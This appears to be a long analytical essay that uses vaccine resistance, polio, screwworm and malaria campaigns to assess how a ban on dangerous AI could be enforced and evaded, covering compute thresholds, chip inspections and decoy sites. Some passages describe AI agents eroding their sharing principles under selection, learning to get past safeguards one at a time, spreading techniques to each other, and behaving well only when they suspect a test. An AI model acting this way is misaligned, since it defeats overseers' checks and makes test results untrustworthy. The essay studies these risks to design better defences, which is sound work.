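Monitoring could have the same effect on AI projects, even without deliberate evasion. Suppose inspectors shut down every unlicensed project that uses a lot of power at one site. The remaining projects will be those that happened to use less power or to work at several sites. If other developers then copy them, hidden projects will become harder to find on average.

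### Why vaccines usually keep working

Vaccines also put pathogens under strong pressure to change, yet they fail much less often than drugs. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most samples of one common bacterium in British hospitals were resistant to it. Most human vaccines still work after decades, and smallpox never produced a strain that could spread between vaccinated people. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) attributes the difference to two features of vaccines.

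One is that vaccines act early. Doctors usually prescribe drugs after a patient falls ill, when the pathogen has already multiplied enormously and may be spreading to others. A vaccinated person's immune system attacks while there are still few copies. In an experiment on rodents, tuberculosis vaccination cut the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Vaccination therefore keeps *N* in the formula small. It also gives a partly resistant strain less chance to spread, because the infection often ends before the patient can pass it on.

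The other feature is that vaccines train the immune system to attack many parts of the pathogen at once. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. Vaccination therefore works like a combination of many drugs. It also works like what Kennedy and Read call a treatment mosaic, in which doctors give different drugs to different patients so that a change that helps the pathogen in one patient helps it less in the next.

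Vaccines that have lost effectiveness generally let the pathogen multiply and spread, gave protection that a single mutation could defeat, or both. Early vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept the birds healthy but let the virus multiply and spread in them, and the virus evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. Protection against hepatitis B depends almost entirely on one small target made of nine amino acids, and any one of several mutations can let the virus escape it. A bacterial disease broke out on vaccinated fish farms after four lineages of the bacterium independently acquired single mutations that defeated several immune defences at once.

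Kennedy and Read's explanation fits these cases, but they chose the cases after seeing the outcomes. They acknowledge that scientists may have developed vaccines mainly against pathogens less able to change. In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials* (2020), they proposed checking for signs of resistance before a vaccine goes into general use, using samples that trials already collect.

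A ban on training dangerous AI would have the first advantage of a vaccine, since it would act before any dangerous system existed. It is less clear that it would have the second. A regime might combine a compute threshold, a chip count, inspections of data centres and limits on chip factories, but all four work only if dangerous AI needs many chips. A method that needed very few would defeat all of them at once, as a single mutation did in the fish disease. Whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and limits on research would still work, because they do not depend on the number of chips.

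### When the vaccine itself changes

The weakened virus in the oral polio vaccine multiplies in a child's gut and can pass to other people. As it multiplies, it can lose the mutations that made it safe. If most people nearby are immune, it soon runs out of people to infect, but otherwise it can circulate for months and become dangerous again.

This risk is tiny for each dose, but campaigns use many doses. If each dose had a one in 50 million chance of starting an outbreak, a billion doses would start about 20. With a vaccine five times as stable, a billion doses would start about four, and the chance of at least one outbreak would still be 98 per cent.

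Most outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio came from the type 2 strain in the vaccine. Wild type 2 virus had not been seen since 1999, and certifiers declared it eradicated in 2015, so including the type 2 strain in the vaccine seemed to do more harm than good. In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine that protected only against types 1 and 3.

The switch went badly because vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating in some places. Children born after the switch had no gut immunity to type 2, so each year the virus had more people to infect. To stop an outbreak, health workers had to bring back the type 2 oral vaccine, and where they reached too few children, the vaccine started new outbreaks. In the eight years after the switch, type 2 outbreaks paralysed more than 3,000 children. In 2024, an evaluation commissioned by the polio programme called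 the switch an unqualified failure.

Scientists meanwhile redesigned the type 2 vaccine virus to make dangerous changes less likely. Countries began using the new vaccine in March 2021 and had given close to a billion doses by the end of 2023. It has started far fewer outbreaks than the old vaccine probably would have, but in 2023 laboratories traced cases of paralysis in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to the new vaccine.

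*Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports 183 poliovirus detections in WHO's African region between January and July 2026, a third fewer than in 2024. Of these, 133 were vaccine-derived type 2. Five countries had ended their outbreaks, but detections of types 1 and 3 had recently increased. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for stopping type 2 outbreaks.

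A regime for suppressing dangerous AI would face a similar risk if it used AI systems to find and disable others. A monitor that could copy itself and change its own instructions might become a rogue AI. One that could only read records and alert a person would be much safer, but slower to act. The polio programme accepted a live vaccine because it stopped transmission better than the injected one, and AI defenders might face a similar choice between effectiveness and safety.

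### How fast would a compute threshold wear out?

Barnett's range for the yearly fall in the computation that a given capability needs, 3-fold to 60-fold, comes from studies that measured different things.

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which compared more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 months. The paper covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

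The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements made after pre-training. For each level of capability, it tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that level and measured how fast that amount fell. The weighted average was a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. The researcher forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of it being between 2-fold and 200-fold.

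Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The table applies four of these rates to a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today, assuming that the chips do not improve and the training run takes the same time. The draft treaty limits an undeclared cluster to 16 H100s.

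| Yearly fall in computation | Source | Years until 16 chips are enough | Years until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed threshold would not last for decades. Governments could keep lowering it, but they would have to find ever smaller clusters. Barnett thinks a compute-based regime would probably become infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

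The estimates vary so much partly because the data are poor. Companies often don't reveal how much computation they used, and models soon reach the maximum score on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that one such line implies a 30,000-fold improvement in a year, which is not credible.

### Would progress slow under a ban?

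All these rates come from a period when companies were free to do research and kept training larger models. A restraint regime would stop both, so its threshold might last much longer than the table implies.

Much of the measured progress may depend on using more computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Together, these improvements reduced the computation needed by less than 10-fold. From other research, they estimated that improvements they had not tested added less than another 10-fold, so small models had gained less than 100-fold in total.

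Most of the remaining gain seems to come from improvements that matter more in larger models. The main one was the change from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance, but 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more computation to reach. This change and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

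If these results hold, a project with few chips would benefit much less from known methods than a large company does. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, a task that now needs 100,000 chips would need only one chip after about 27 years, rather than three to ten.

However, these experiments used very small models. Epoch AI points out that the largest took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The draft treaty would allow supervised training up to 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times more than the largest experiment. Developers could therefore keep most of the benefit of the transformer under the ban. They would find it harder to discover new methods that help only in even larger runs.

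Another reason to expect slower progress is that developers often use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computation. Such figures make catching up look easier than it is, because they usually leave out the computation used to train the stronger model. Under a ban, there would be no superintelligent model to imitate, so distillation could not produce the first one. It could still help people reproduce the best existing models with less computation.

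Better training data could keep progress going without more computation. Epoch AI thinks data may explain more of the recent gains than new algorithms do. It notes that AI systems kept improving over a year in which training computation grew little. A ban that restricted research on algorithms but ignored data would therefore leave a large source of progress unrestricted.

Nobody can measure in advance how fast AI methods would improve under a ban. A treaty body could estimate this by giving a few supervised teams a fixed number of chips and tracking the teams' progress each year, but their discoveries would be dangerous if they leaked. Planners might do better to assume fast progress when setting the threshold and raise it if progress proves slow, since methods are almost impossible to withdraw once they are public.

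### AI systems that do AI research

The draft treaty's limits on research rely on keeping track of a few thousand people. Barnett warns that such limits would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Suppose that 1,000 research projects a year escape the restrictions, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a method that makes the compute threshold useless. The resistance formula then gives about a 10 per cent chance of such a discovery in one year and a 63 per cent chance over ten years. If AI systems let the same people run 100 times as many projects, the discovery would be almost certain within the first year.

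Progress could also speed itself up if better AI systems were better at research. Economists of AI describe this with a number, *r*, which is 1 if doubling the total research done so far also doubles efficiency. If *r* is above 1, progress from automated research would tend to accelerate, and if it is below 1, progress would slow down. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate after the initial boost from automation.

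Epoch AI is more sceptical, because many gains may require larger training runs as well as more research. It still puts the chance of efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a single year at roughly 15 per cent. That would reduce the 100,000-chip task to one chip.

Physical limits on efficiency might not keep the training of dangerous AI above a compute threshold. Forethought estimates that if a system able to fully automate AI research took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, efficiency could then improve between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold before reaching its limits, though it says this involves a lot of guesswork. Even a million-fold improvement would cut the training to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no permission.

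Automated research would still need chips. If inspectors could see what most of the world's chips were doing, they might detect a large automated research effort more easily than they could detect a few people working on paper. Inspections would help less if a small cluster could do useful research.

### Selection among AI agents

AI systems might also change in ways no developer intended. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates a population of AI agents whose duty to share with humans puts them at a disadvantage when they compete with one another.

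The simulation starts with 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A language model runs each farm according to a short "constitution", a list of principles in plain English. Each round, the agents choose seeds and decide whether to trade with a randomly chosen partner, whose constitution they can read. If a barley farm and a hops farm agree to trade, they produce beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms close every round. The agents that invested most are the most likely to take over the vacant places, and their constitutions are copied to the new farms.

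Each agent also revises its constitution after every round, with a 25 per cent chance that one principle is rewritten from scratch. Nobody tells the agents to become less generous. Chassang ran the simulation ten times with each of four starting constitutions, for 100 rounds per run. All four required agents to give at least half of their beer to humans, though the last allowed 30 per cent when a trading partner did not share.

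| Starting constitution | Rule about trading | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | Refuse partners who do not share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | Also refuse partners who do not enforce sharing | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Relax these rules when sharing becomes rare | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

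Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, the populations that began with the first three constitutions gave humans only about 6 per cent of their beer. Many agents still had some principle about sharing, but it had weakened, become conditional, or given way to notes about seeds and growth.

A simple version of Chassang's mathematics explains why strict enforcement can collapse. Let *u* be the share of agents that are selfish, and *s* the share of beer that enforcers give away. Selfish agents can trade only with each other, so they grow in proportion to *u*. Enforcers also trade only with each other but give away part of what they make, so they grow in proportion to (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*). The two groups grow equally fast when

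*u* = (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*)

If enforcers give away half of their beer, a few selfish agents will die out, but once selfish agents pass a third of the population they will tend to take over. Enforcers must then pass two thirds to win the population back. With repeated random changes, the population therefore ends up selfish far more often than not. The pragmatic agents did better because they stopped putting themselves at such a disadvantage when they were outnumbered.

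Some of the decline comes from random rewriting rather than competition. A constitution has room for ten principles, and each has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being randomly rewritten each round. That alone would replace half of the original sharing principles in about 27 rounds. Chassang chose high rates of change and replacement to make the simulation faster and cheaper, so we can learn little about real systems from how quickly the principles declined. The differences between the four constitutions are more informative, since all of them faced the same rates.

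Real agents also differ from the farmers in how they spread. Chassang finds no evidence that the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face made full copies of themselves, but argues that ideas and techniques spread among them through a shared message board. The agents in the simulation can discipline each other only because they need to trade and can read each other's principles. Chassang accepts that this discipline would fail if a few integrated producers dominated the economy.

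### What antibiotics suggest for AI safeguards

Chassang draws lessons about AI from antibiotic resistance. A dose of antibiotic too weak to kill ordinary bacteria still favours the resistant ones. Similarly, an agent that repeatedly meets a weak safeguard but isn't contained can learn to get past it. Bacteria can also pass resistance to other species on small rings of DNA called plasmids, much as agents can pass on what they have learned through files, prompts and code. A safeguard that fails in one laboratory may therefore soon fail in others.

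Two safeguards can lose much of their combined strength if an agent can work on them separately. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each safeguard on any attempt. If it must pass both at once and learns nothing from failure, 1,000 attempts give it about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If it can work on one at a time and keep what it learns, 1,000 attempts at each give it about a 40 per cent chance. The laboratory therefore needs to stop the agent after the first few failures, and to find and remove anything the agent has written for others to use.

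Researchers still need to test safeguards, and tests can reveal likely weaknesses in time to fix them. Chassang compares these tests with experiments that deliberately breed resistant bacteria and require approval and secure laboratories. How strict the rules are for an AI experiment should depend on the abilities it might produce, not just on the model it starts with. A laboratory that runs such experiments with poor security puts everyone else at risk.

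Doctors also keep some antibiotics in reserve for infections that nothing else can cure. Chassang suggests keeping some AI models out of general use so that they can monitor and control other models that have had no chance to adapt to them. This could work while developers are still allowed to build stronger models. It is poorly suited to a ban on stronger models, because the reserved models could not improve while publicly available ones caught up. Under a ban, defenders would have to hold back monitoring methods and test questions instead.

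### Planned evasion and planned defence

The comparison with bacteria fails because mutations occur at random, whichever drug is used, and nearly all of them are useless against it. An AI agent, or a government that wants a secret project, can study a safeguard before trying to get past it. In the formula, *u* then rises as the evader learns instead of staying small and fixed, and a single well-planned attempt may be enough.

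A threat that can plan can also wait for a good opportunity. Doctors get some warning of resistant bacteria because patients fail to recover. A capable agent might behave well whenever it suspected a test and break the rules only when it expected to succeed. Good results from repeated tests would then be weaker evidence than they are for a drug. Chassang recognises this limit and suggests that agents may resemble insurgents, who plan ahead and hide among a larger population. Governments fighting insurgents rely on information from civilians, and Chassang would similarly train ordinary AI agents to recognise bad behaviour in other agents, keep the evidence and report it.

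Defenders can also plan, and this has helped them control malaria despite resistance. Nets that add a second active ingredient, either another insecticide or a chemical that counters resistance, rose from 10 per cent of those shipped to sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 to 84 per cent in 2024. Countries in the Greater Mekong region of Southeast Asia, where artemisinin resistance first appeared, worked together to cut local infections with the deadliest malaria parasite by 89 per cent between 2015 and 2024. They used effective drugs, good surveillance and steady funding. Several African countries now plan to use more than one standard treatment, which would make each type of resistance less useful to the parasite.

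AI inspectors could borrow this last idea by using different checks at different sites and changing them without notice, so that a trick that worked at one data centre might fail at the next. They could also combine measures that rely on different sources of evidence, such as chip records and human informants, so that no single trick would defeat them all.

But governments enforcing an AI ban would have less time to learn than malaria programmes have had. Health officials could watch a drug fail in some places and replace it before it failed everywhere, whereas a covert AI project might need to succeed only once. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, governments would have to cut the compute threshold to a hundredth of its level every two years to keep the ban equally strict. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could delay each cut while researchers elsewhere kept looking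 for better methods.

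## How long can permanent containment hold?

The New World screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. For decades the campaign to contain it was among the most successful in pest control. The United States declared the fly eradicated at home in 1966, helped drive it out of Mexico and Central America, and from 2006 helped hold it at a barrier in eastern Panama. This was elimination rather than eradication, because the fly still lived in South America. The barrier held for about 16 years, until flies got past it in 2022 and 2023. They reached Texas in June 2026.

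### Knipling's arithmetic

A female screwworm normally mates only once. Before the Second World War, Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), realised that a female that mated with a sterile male would therefore leave no offspring. A government could destroy a population by rearing flies in a factory, sterilising them and releasing enough of them.

Suppose that an area has 1 million wild flies, which multiply fivefold each generation if nobody interferes. If aircraft drop 9 million sterile flies, only about one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 5 × 1,000,000 × 1/10 = 500,000 flies. A second release of 9 million does far more damage, because sterile flies now outnumber wild ones by 18 to one. With *W* wild flies, *S* sterile flies and growth by a factor of *g*, the next generation numbers

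*g* × *W* × *W* / (*W* + *S*)

The table shows what happens to three wild populations when 9 million new sterile flies are added to each one every generation. In the middle column, sterile males are 40 per cent as successful as wild males at finding mates.

| Generation | 1 million wild flies | 1 million wild flies, weak sterile males | 10 million wild flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 1.09 million | 26 million |
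| 2 | 132,000 | 1.26 million | 98 million |
| 3 | 9,500 | 1.63 million | 449 million |
| 4 | 50 | 2.55 million | 2.2 billion |

Real populations would run out of animals to infest long before reaching the largest of these numbers. The first column shows why the method works so well at the end of a campaign. Sterile males look for the last wild females themselves, and each female meets more of them as the wild population shrinks. Smallpox searchers, by contrast, had to work harder to find each case as cases became rare.

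In the last column, the same release fails. To shrink a population, a programme needs more than (*g* − 1) sterile flies for each wild one, which is four when growth is fivefold. Nine million sterile flies can therefore shrink a wild population only if it is below 2.25 million. A programme with enough flies for an ordinary year may be unable to regain control if the wild population grows past that limit.

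A barrier also has to work while new flies keep arriving. If 500,000 wild flies enter the area every generation, the same release holds the population at about 1 million indefinitely. If 550,000 enter, the population keeps growing, to 1.2 million after ten generations, 1.6 million after fifteen and 16 million by the twenty-second. A generation takes about three weeks, so for most of a year the failing barrier would look much like a working one.

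### From Curaçao to the Darién Gap

Early trials of sterile screwworm flies showed how much isolation matters. In one, up to 80 per cent of the egg masses collected from goats failed to hatch, but females that had already mated kept flying in from the mainland. According to the UN's agriculture agency, FAO, USDA scientists then chose Curaçao, a 440-square-kilometre island 65 kilometres off Venezuela. They released 300 sterile flies per square kilometre each week, and the screwworm was gone in less than six months.

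The mainland United States had no such isolation. It recorded 473 cases in 1971, five years after the 1966 declaration, and about 95,000 in 1972. *Democrats’ and Republicans’ Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026), a fact-checking article, cites David Taylor, an entomologist who worked on the USDA programme, as saying that the country did not really become free of the fly until 1980. By then the United States was working with Mexico to push the fly south.

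The Darién Gap, the narrow land between Panama and Colombia, was a much cheaper place to stop. At the density used on Curaçao, 100 million flies a week would cover about 330,000 square kilometres, more than four times the area of Panama but only a sixth of the area of Mexico. COPEG, a joint commission of Panama and the United States, completed a factory in Panama in 2006 that could produce that many flies. The Congressional Research Service puts the American share of COPEG's funding at 90 per cent, and cites a USDA estimate that this saved the US cattle industry $2.3 billion a year. Panama typically had about 25 cases a year.

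While the barrier held, governments gave up the capacity to fight a larger outbreak. KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight* reports that the programme released 500 million sterile flies a week in the 1960s and 1970s, from factories that have long since closed. Another factory, in Chiapas in southern Mexico, closed in 2012. Taylor blamed overconfidence. Joseph Annelli, a former USDA emergency official, says that several governments came to see the extra capacity as unnecessary. The remaining capacity still supplied enough sterile flies to end a small outbreak among deer in Florida in 2016.

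### The fly returns

*New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*, by the USDA's inspection service, APHIS, records more than 6,500 cases in Panama in 2023. Panama declared an emergency that July, according to the review *Of cattle and humans*. By then the fly had reached Costa Rica. It was in Nicaragua by March 2024 and Mexico by November. Scientific American's *Flesh-Eating Screwworm Parasites Are Headed to the U.S.* puts the distance it travelled at some 1,400 miles in about two years. By October 2026, the outbreak had affected more than 209,400 animals and 2,850 people in Central America and Mexico, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026).

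On 3 June 2026 APHIS's *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States* reported that a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, had screwworm maggots in its navel. Officials set up a 20-kilometre zone, restricted animal movement and began releasing sterile flies from the ground, in addition to the 4 million a week that aircraft were already dropping there.

For a while this seemed to work. The United States had 30 cases in June, 14 in July and 4 in August, and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins pointed to these figures as evidence of success. Taylor had warned in July that the low numbers probably would not last, citing the rise from 473 cases to nearly 100,000 in the early 1970s. The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026) counted 139 cases in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by mid-November. *Flesh-Eating Parasite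 Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reports more than 100 in November alone, which, with the 86 from earlier months, brings the total since June to more than 186.

### Why did the barrier fail?

Nobody has established the cause. A good explanation has to account for both why the breach came after 16 quiet years and the speed of the spread that followed.

Taylor suspected the sterile flies themselves, as does Paul Kaiser, a geneticist who held senior posts at two fly factories. By 2022 the Panama factory had been breeding one strain for 16 years, although entomologists recommend a new strain at least every eight years. Flies bred in a factory for many generations can become less acceptable to wild mates. Staff checked the flies' basic functions but had no direct way to measure how well they competed in the forest. In July 2023 COPEG's director said the fly had not been effective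 enough. This explanation fits the timing, and the middle column of the table shows how much damage weak males could do, but the evidence is circumstantial.

The evidence about cattle smuggling is stronger, but it concerns how screwworm spread more than how it got past the barrier. Keatts, Guerra and colleagues note in *Illegal cattle trade brings New World Screwworm to wildlife* that Honduras and Mexico both first detected screwworm in illegally imported animals. Known smuggling routes run from Nicaragua to Mexico and avoid veterinary checks. Kaiser doubts that smuggling started the outbreak, because people had taken infested animals from Colombia into the Darién every year while the barrier held.

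That objection is weaker if the pressure on the barrier was growing. Maxwell Scott, an entomologist who develops screwworm strains, says cases had been rising on the Colombian side. In Salon's *We once rid the US of this nasty parasite* (2025), a USDA programme manager says farming had expanded into the barrier region and more cattle were moving there. As the example with 550,000 arrivals shows, a modest increase can be enough. More cattle also give the flies more wounds to lay eggs in. If that raised the wild population's growth from fivefold to tenfold, 9 million sterile flies could suppress only 1 million wild ones instead of 2.25 million.

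Reduced inspection explains less. The United States cancelled funding for some screwworm monitoring in Central America in early 2025, but the fly had already reached Mexico. The Tico Times points to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had earlier interrupted sterile-fly work across the region. That date fits better, but the strain was ageing and farms were spreading in the same years, so the effects are hard to separate. Lee Haines, a biologist quoted in ABC News' *What to know about the New World screwworm fly* (2026), considers climate change a key factor. Warmer winters could help the fly survive farther north, but they do little to explain a breach in Panama, which was always warm enough.

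Having only one factory best explains why governments could not repair the breach, although it did not cause the breach either. Rollins estimated that they needed 400 to 500 million flies a week, when Panama could make 100 million. Taylor thought the fly's arrival in the United States was inevitable once it had reached Nicaragua. Half of the factory's output was also sterile females, which were of little use. Scott tested a male-only strain in the field in 2018, but COPEG decided not to mass-produce it.

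A second factory opened in Chiapas in June 2026. A Texas plant able to release 300 million flies a week should follow in April 2027, almost four years after Panama declared its emergency. Meanwhile, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of sterile flies is hampering the American response.

### Malaria after the spraying stopped

Screwworm broke through while governments were still running the barrier, but malaria has more often returned after governments reduced their efforts. The plan for the global campaign of 1955–1969 was to spray houses for a few years, until the parasite had nearly died out in people, and then to rely on health workers to find and treat the remaining cases. The mosquitoes would still be there, so any case the workers missed could restart transmission.

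Sri Lanka came very close to eliminating malaria, with only 17 recorded cases in 1963. It then stopped routine spraying, and its surveillance was too weak to catch the parasite's return. In 1969 it had more than half a million cases. Sri Lanka did not record its last locally acquired case until 2012.

*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen et al., 2012) reviewed 75 resurgences in 61 countries and collected the causes listed in the original reports. Many reports listed more than one.

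| Cause given | Resurgences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Conditions more favourable to transmission, such as migration or weather | 44 | 59% |
| Resistance to drugs or insecticides | 24 | 32% |

The most common reason the 68 programmes weakened was a lack of money or other resources. The review does not prove that cuts caused all these epidemics. Local officials may have been inclined to blame budgets, and a list of resurgences leaves out places where a programme shrank and malaria did not return. Even so, resistance, which contributed so much to the global campaign's failure, appears as a cause only about a third as often as weakened effort.

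Malaria control reduced transmission without removing the conditions that allowed it. A ban on superintelligence would have the same weakness. If inspections lapsed after twenty years without incident, a developer could start with whatever chips and published methods existed by then.

### What continues after the last case

Ending vaccination has drawbacks even after a disease has been eradicated. The smallpox vaccine also protects against related viruses, including the one that causes mpox, which has similar symptoms but is less deadly. *From smallpox to mpox* (Geddes, 2024) describes what happened as that protection faded.

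WHO foresaw the danger and paid for an active search for mpox in Africa between 1981 and 1986. Scientists used the data to model future outbreaks. They concluded that outbreaks would grow as immunity declined, but that the virus was unlikely to persist among people. The search then ended. The modellers had expected people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo to move to cities, away from infected animals. Instead, civil war drove many of them deeper into the forest, where they depended on wild meat. The virus also evolved to spread more easily between people.

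For about two decades, nobody had good data on how common mpox was. In the mid-2000s, the epidemiologist Anne Rimoin and colleagues searched some of the same areas and found that its incidence had risen 20-fold. People who had received the smallpox vaccine were about five times less likely to catch it. An international outbreak in 2022–23 caused at least 99,176 cases and 208 deaths, and WHO declared another emergency over mpox in August 2024.

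Few experts think that governments should have kept vaccinating everyone against smallpox. Between 14 and 52 of every million people receiving their first dose had a potentially life-threatening reaction. Vaccinating the roughly 130 million children born each year would therefore cause about 1,800 to 6,800 such reactions annually, to prevent a disease that no longer exists. Rimoin accepts the decision to stop vaccination but criticises the lack of investment in surveillance. A small permanent staff would also have preserved skills. To give some of the older vaccines, health workers now have to relearn how to use the two-pronged needle that the smallpox campaign made routine.

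The polio programme plans to keep much more running. Its new strategy, which Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* describes, went to WHO's member states in May 2026. It would take effect once certifiers had confirmed that wild type 1 virus was eradicated and vaccine-derived type 2 eliminated. Countries would then withdraw the oral vaccine from routine use, since it can start outbreaks, but they would continue to:

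- immunise children, using the injected vaccine
- search for the virus
- prepare for outbreaks and respond to them
- guard the laboratories and vaccine factories that hold live virus

The strategy includes a cost estimate for ten years, but its technical standards are meant to keep the world free of polio "in perpetuity". Even after eradication, polio would have to be suppressed indefinitely, because people could release the virus from a laboratory or rebuild it. For that reason, David Heymann, an epidemiologist who investigated early mpox cases, would be wary of ever ending polio vaccination. A campaign that removed every running copy of a rogue AI would face the same problem if someone might still have its weights.

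### The chip supply chain as a barrier

Chip manufacturing is the nearest thing in AI to the Darién Gap. A few factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and Barnett notes that they depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Inspectors at these places could register every new chip, but not the chips that buyers have already dispersed.

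Inspectors could tolerate small leaks in this barrier for longer than in Panama's, because chips do not reproduce. If 1 per cent of new chips escape registration every year, the hidden share of that output stays at 1 per cent. A single screwworm lineage that grew fivefold each generation could produce nearly 10 million flies after ten generations. But inspectors would lose this advantage if better training methods kept multiplying what each hidden chip could do.

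But unlike Panama's geography, the concentration of chip-making isn't permanent. Barnett writes that it could end if manufacturing equipment spreads to more countries, or if someone invents a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. Barnett considers the invention unlikely in the near term, since new processes have taken decades to mature. The spread of equipment depends on policy, and Barnett wants governments to allow the equipment only into places likely to accept inspection.

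Export controls of this kind can also backfire, because a country that cannot buy the machines has a reason to develop its own. China has both the motive and the money to do so. If it built a separate supply chain, inspectors would need access to a second set of factories and suppliers, though monitoring would still be possible, particularly if China had signed the treaty. Each additional factory would also increase the risk of cheating. If each factory independently had a 2 per cent chance of secretly diverting chips in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10 per cent with five factories and 64 per cent with fifty.

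The screwworm barrier lasted 16 years against an insect that could not plan a way through it. Governments might try to build around a chip barrier, so the slow pace of past chip-making may be a poor guide to how long the barrier would last.

### Spare capacity for AI inspectors

An AI inspectorate could fail in the same way as the Panama factory, by having only enough capacity for quiet years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require a state to accept up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. If a country has one covert site among 25 suspicious ones, inspecting 20 at random gives an 80 per cent chance of including it. With 100 suspicious sites, the chance falls to 20 per cent. A state could deliberately lower the chance by putting up suspicious-looking buildings that contained nothing illegal. The treaty could counter this by letting the limit rise with the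 number of credible leads, but only if enough trained inspectors were available.

Inspectors would also need a replacement ready for each important method. Panama's factory kept using one strain long after the recommended replacement date, without a good way to measure whether it still worked. A treaty body could make a similar mistake with tamper-proof cameras or the software that checks what chips are doing. To avoid this, it could set a replacement date for each tool, test the tools at real sites, and develop the next version before anyone found a way around the current one.

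Inspectors would need extra people most if someone defeated a tool they used everywhere. Suppose that 1,000 data centres rely on the same monitoring device and an engineer finds a way to make it give false readings. If each team can check one site a week by hand, 50 teams would need 20 weeks to visit them all, while 250 teams would need four weeks.

Governments could switch off the chips until the teams arrived, but the screwworm outbreak suggests they would not want to keep them off for long. The United States stopped importing Mexican cattle in November 2024, resumed in February 2025 and stopped again that May. It began a phased reopening in August 2026, and in December it was still refusing ranchers' requests to halt imports again, although Mexico had more than 1,500 active cases. Shutting down a large part of the world's AI computing would cost far more than a cattle ban. Owners would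 press to restart within days, so governments would have to hire and train most of the extra inspectors before an emergency. In quiet years the inspectors could do random audits and search for decoy projects, which would keep them in practice and make them harder to dismiss as idle.

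## Will states keep paying for monitoring and complying with it?

Inspectors can work only while governments keep paying them and letting them in. In a campaign against a disease, one government that does neither can undo the work of all the others. The economist Scott Barrett (2004) points out in *Eradication versus control* that eradication depends on the place where conditions are worst, which economists call a weakest-link problem. A high worldwide vaccination rate does not make up for one country where too few people are vaccinated.

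*Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, describes how a local refusal to comply set back polio eradication. By 2004 the campaign had run for 16 years, spent more than $3 billion and involved some 20 million volunteers. Local leaders in the northern Nigerian state of Kano then refused to join a national vaccination day, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that cause sterility. Polio spread to nine countries that had been free of it, and health workers had to run extra campaigns in an area with more than 300 million people.

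### A game between two states

Whether a government tries to eliminate a disease depends partly on what it expects other governments to do. Suppose states A and B each spend a total of 10 units over the years controlling a disease. Eliminating it at home would cost each state another 4. If both succeed, both can stop vaccinating and save the 10. If only one succeeds, it must keep vaccinating against cases from abroad, so in this simplified example it saves nothing. The table shows what each state gains or loses compared with continuing to control the disease. In the last column, a civil war raises B's cost of elimination from 4 to 15.

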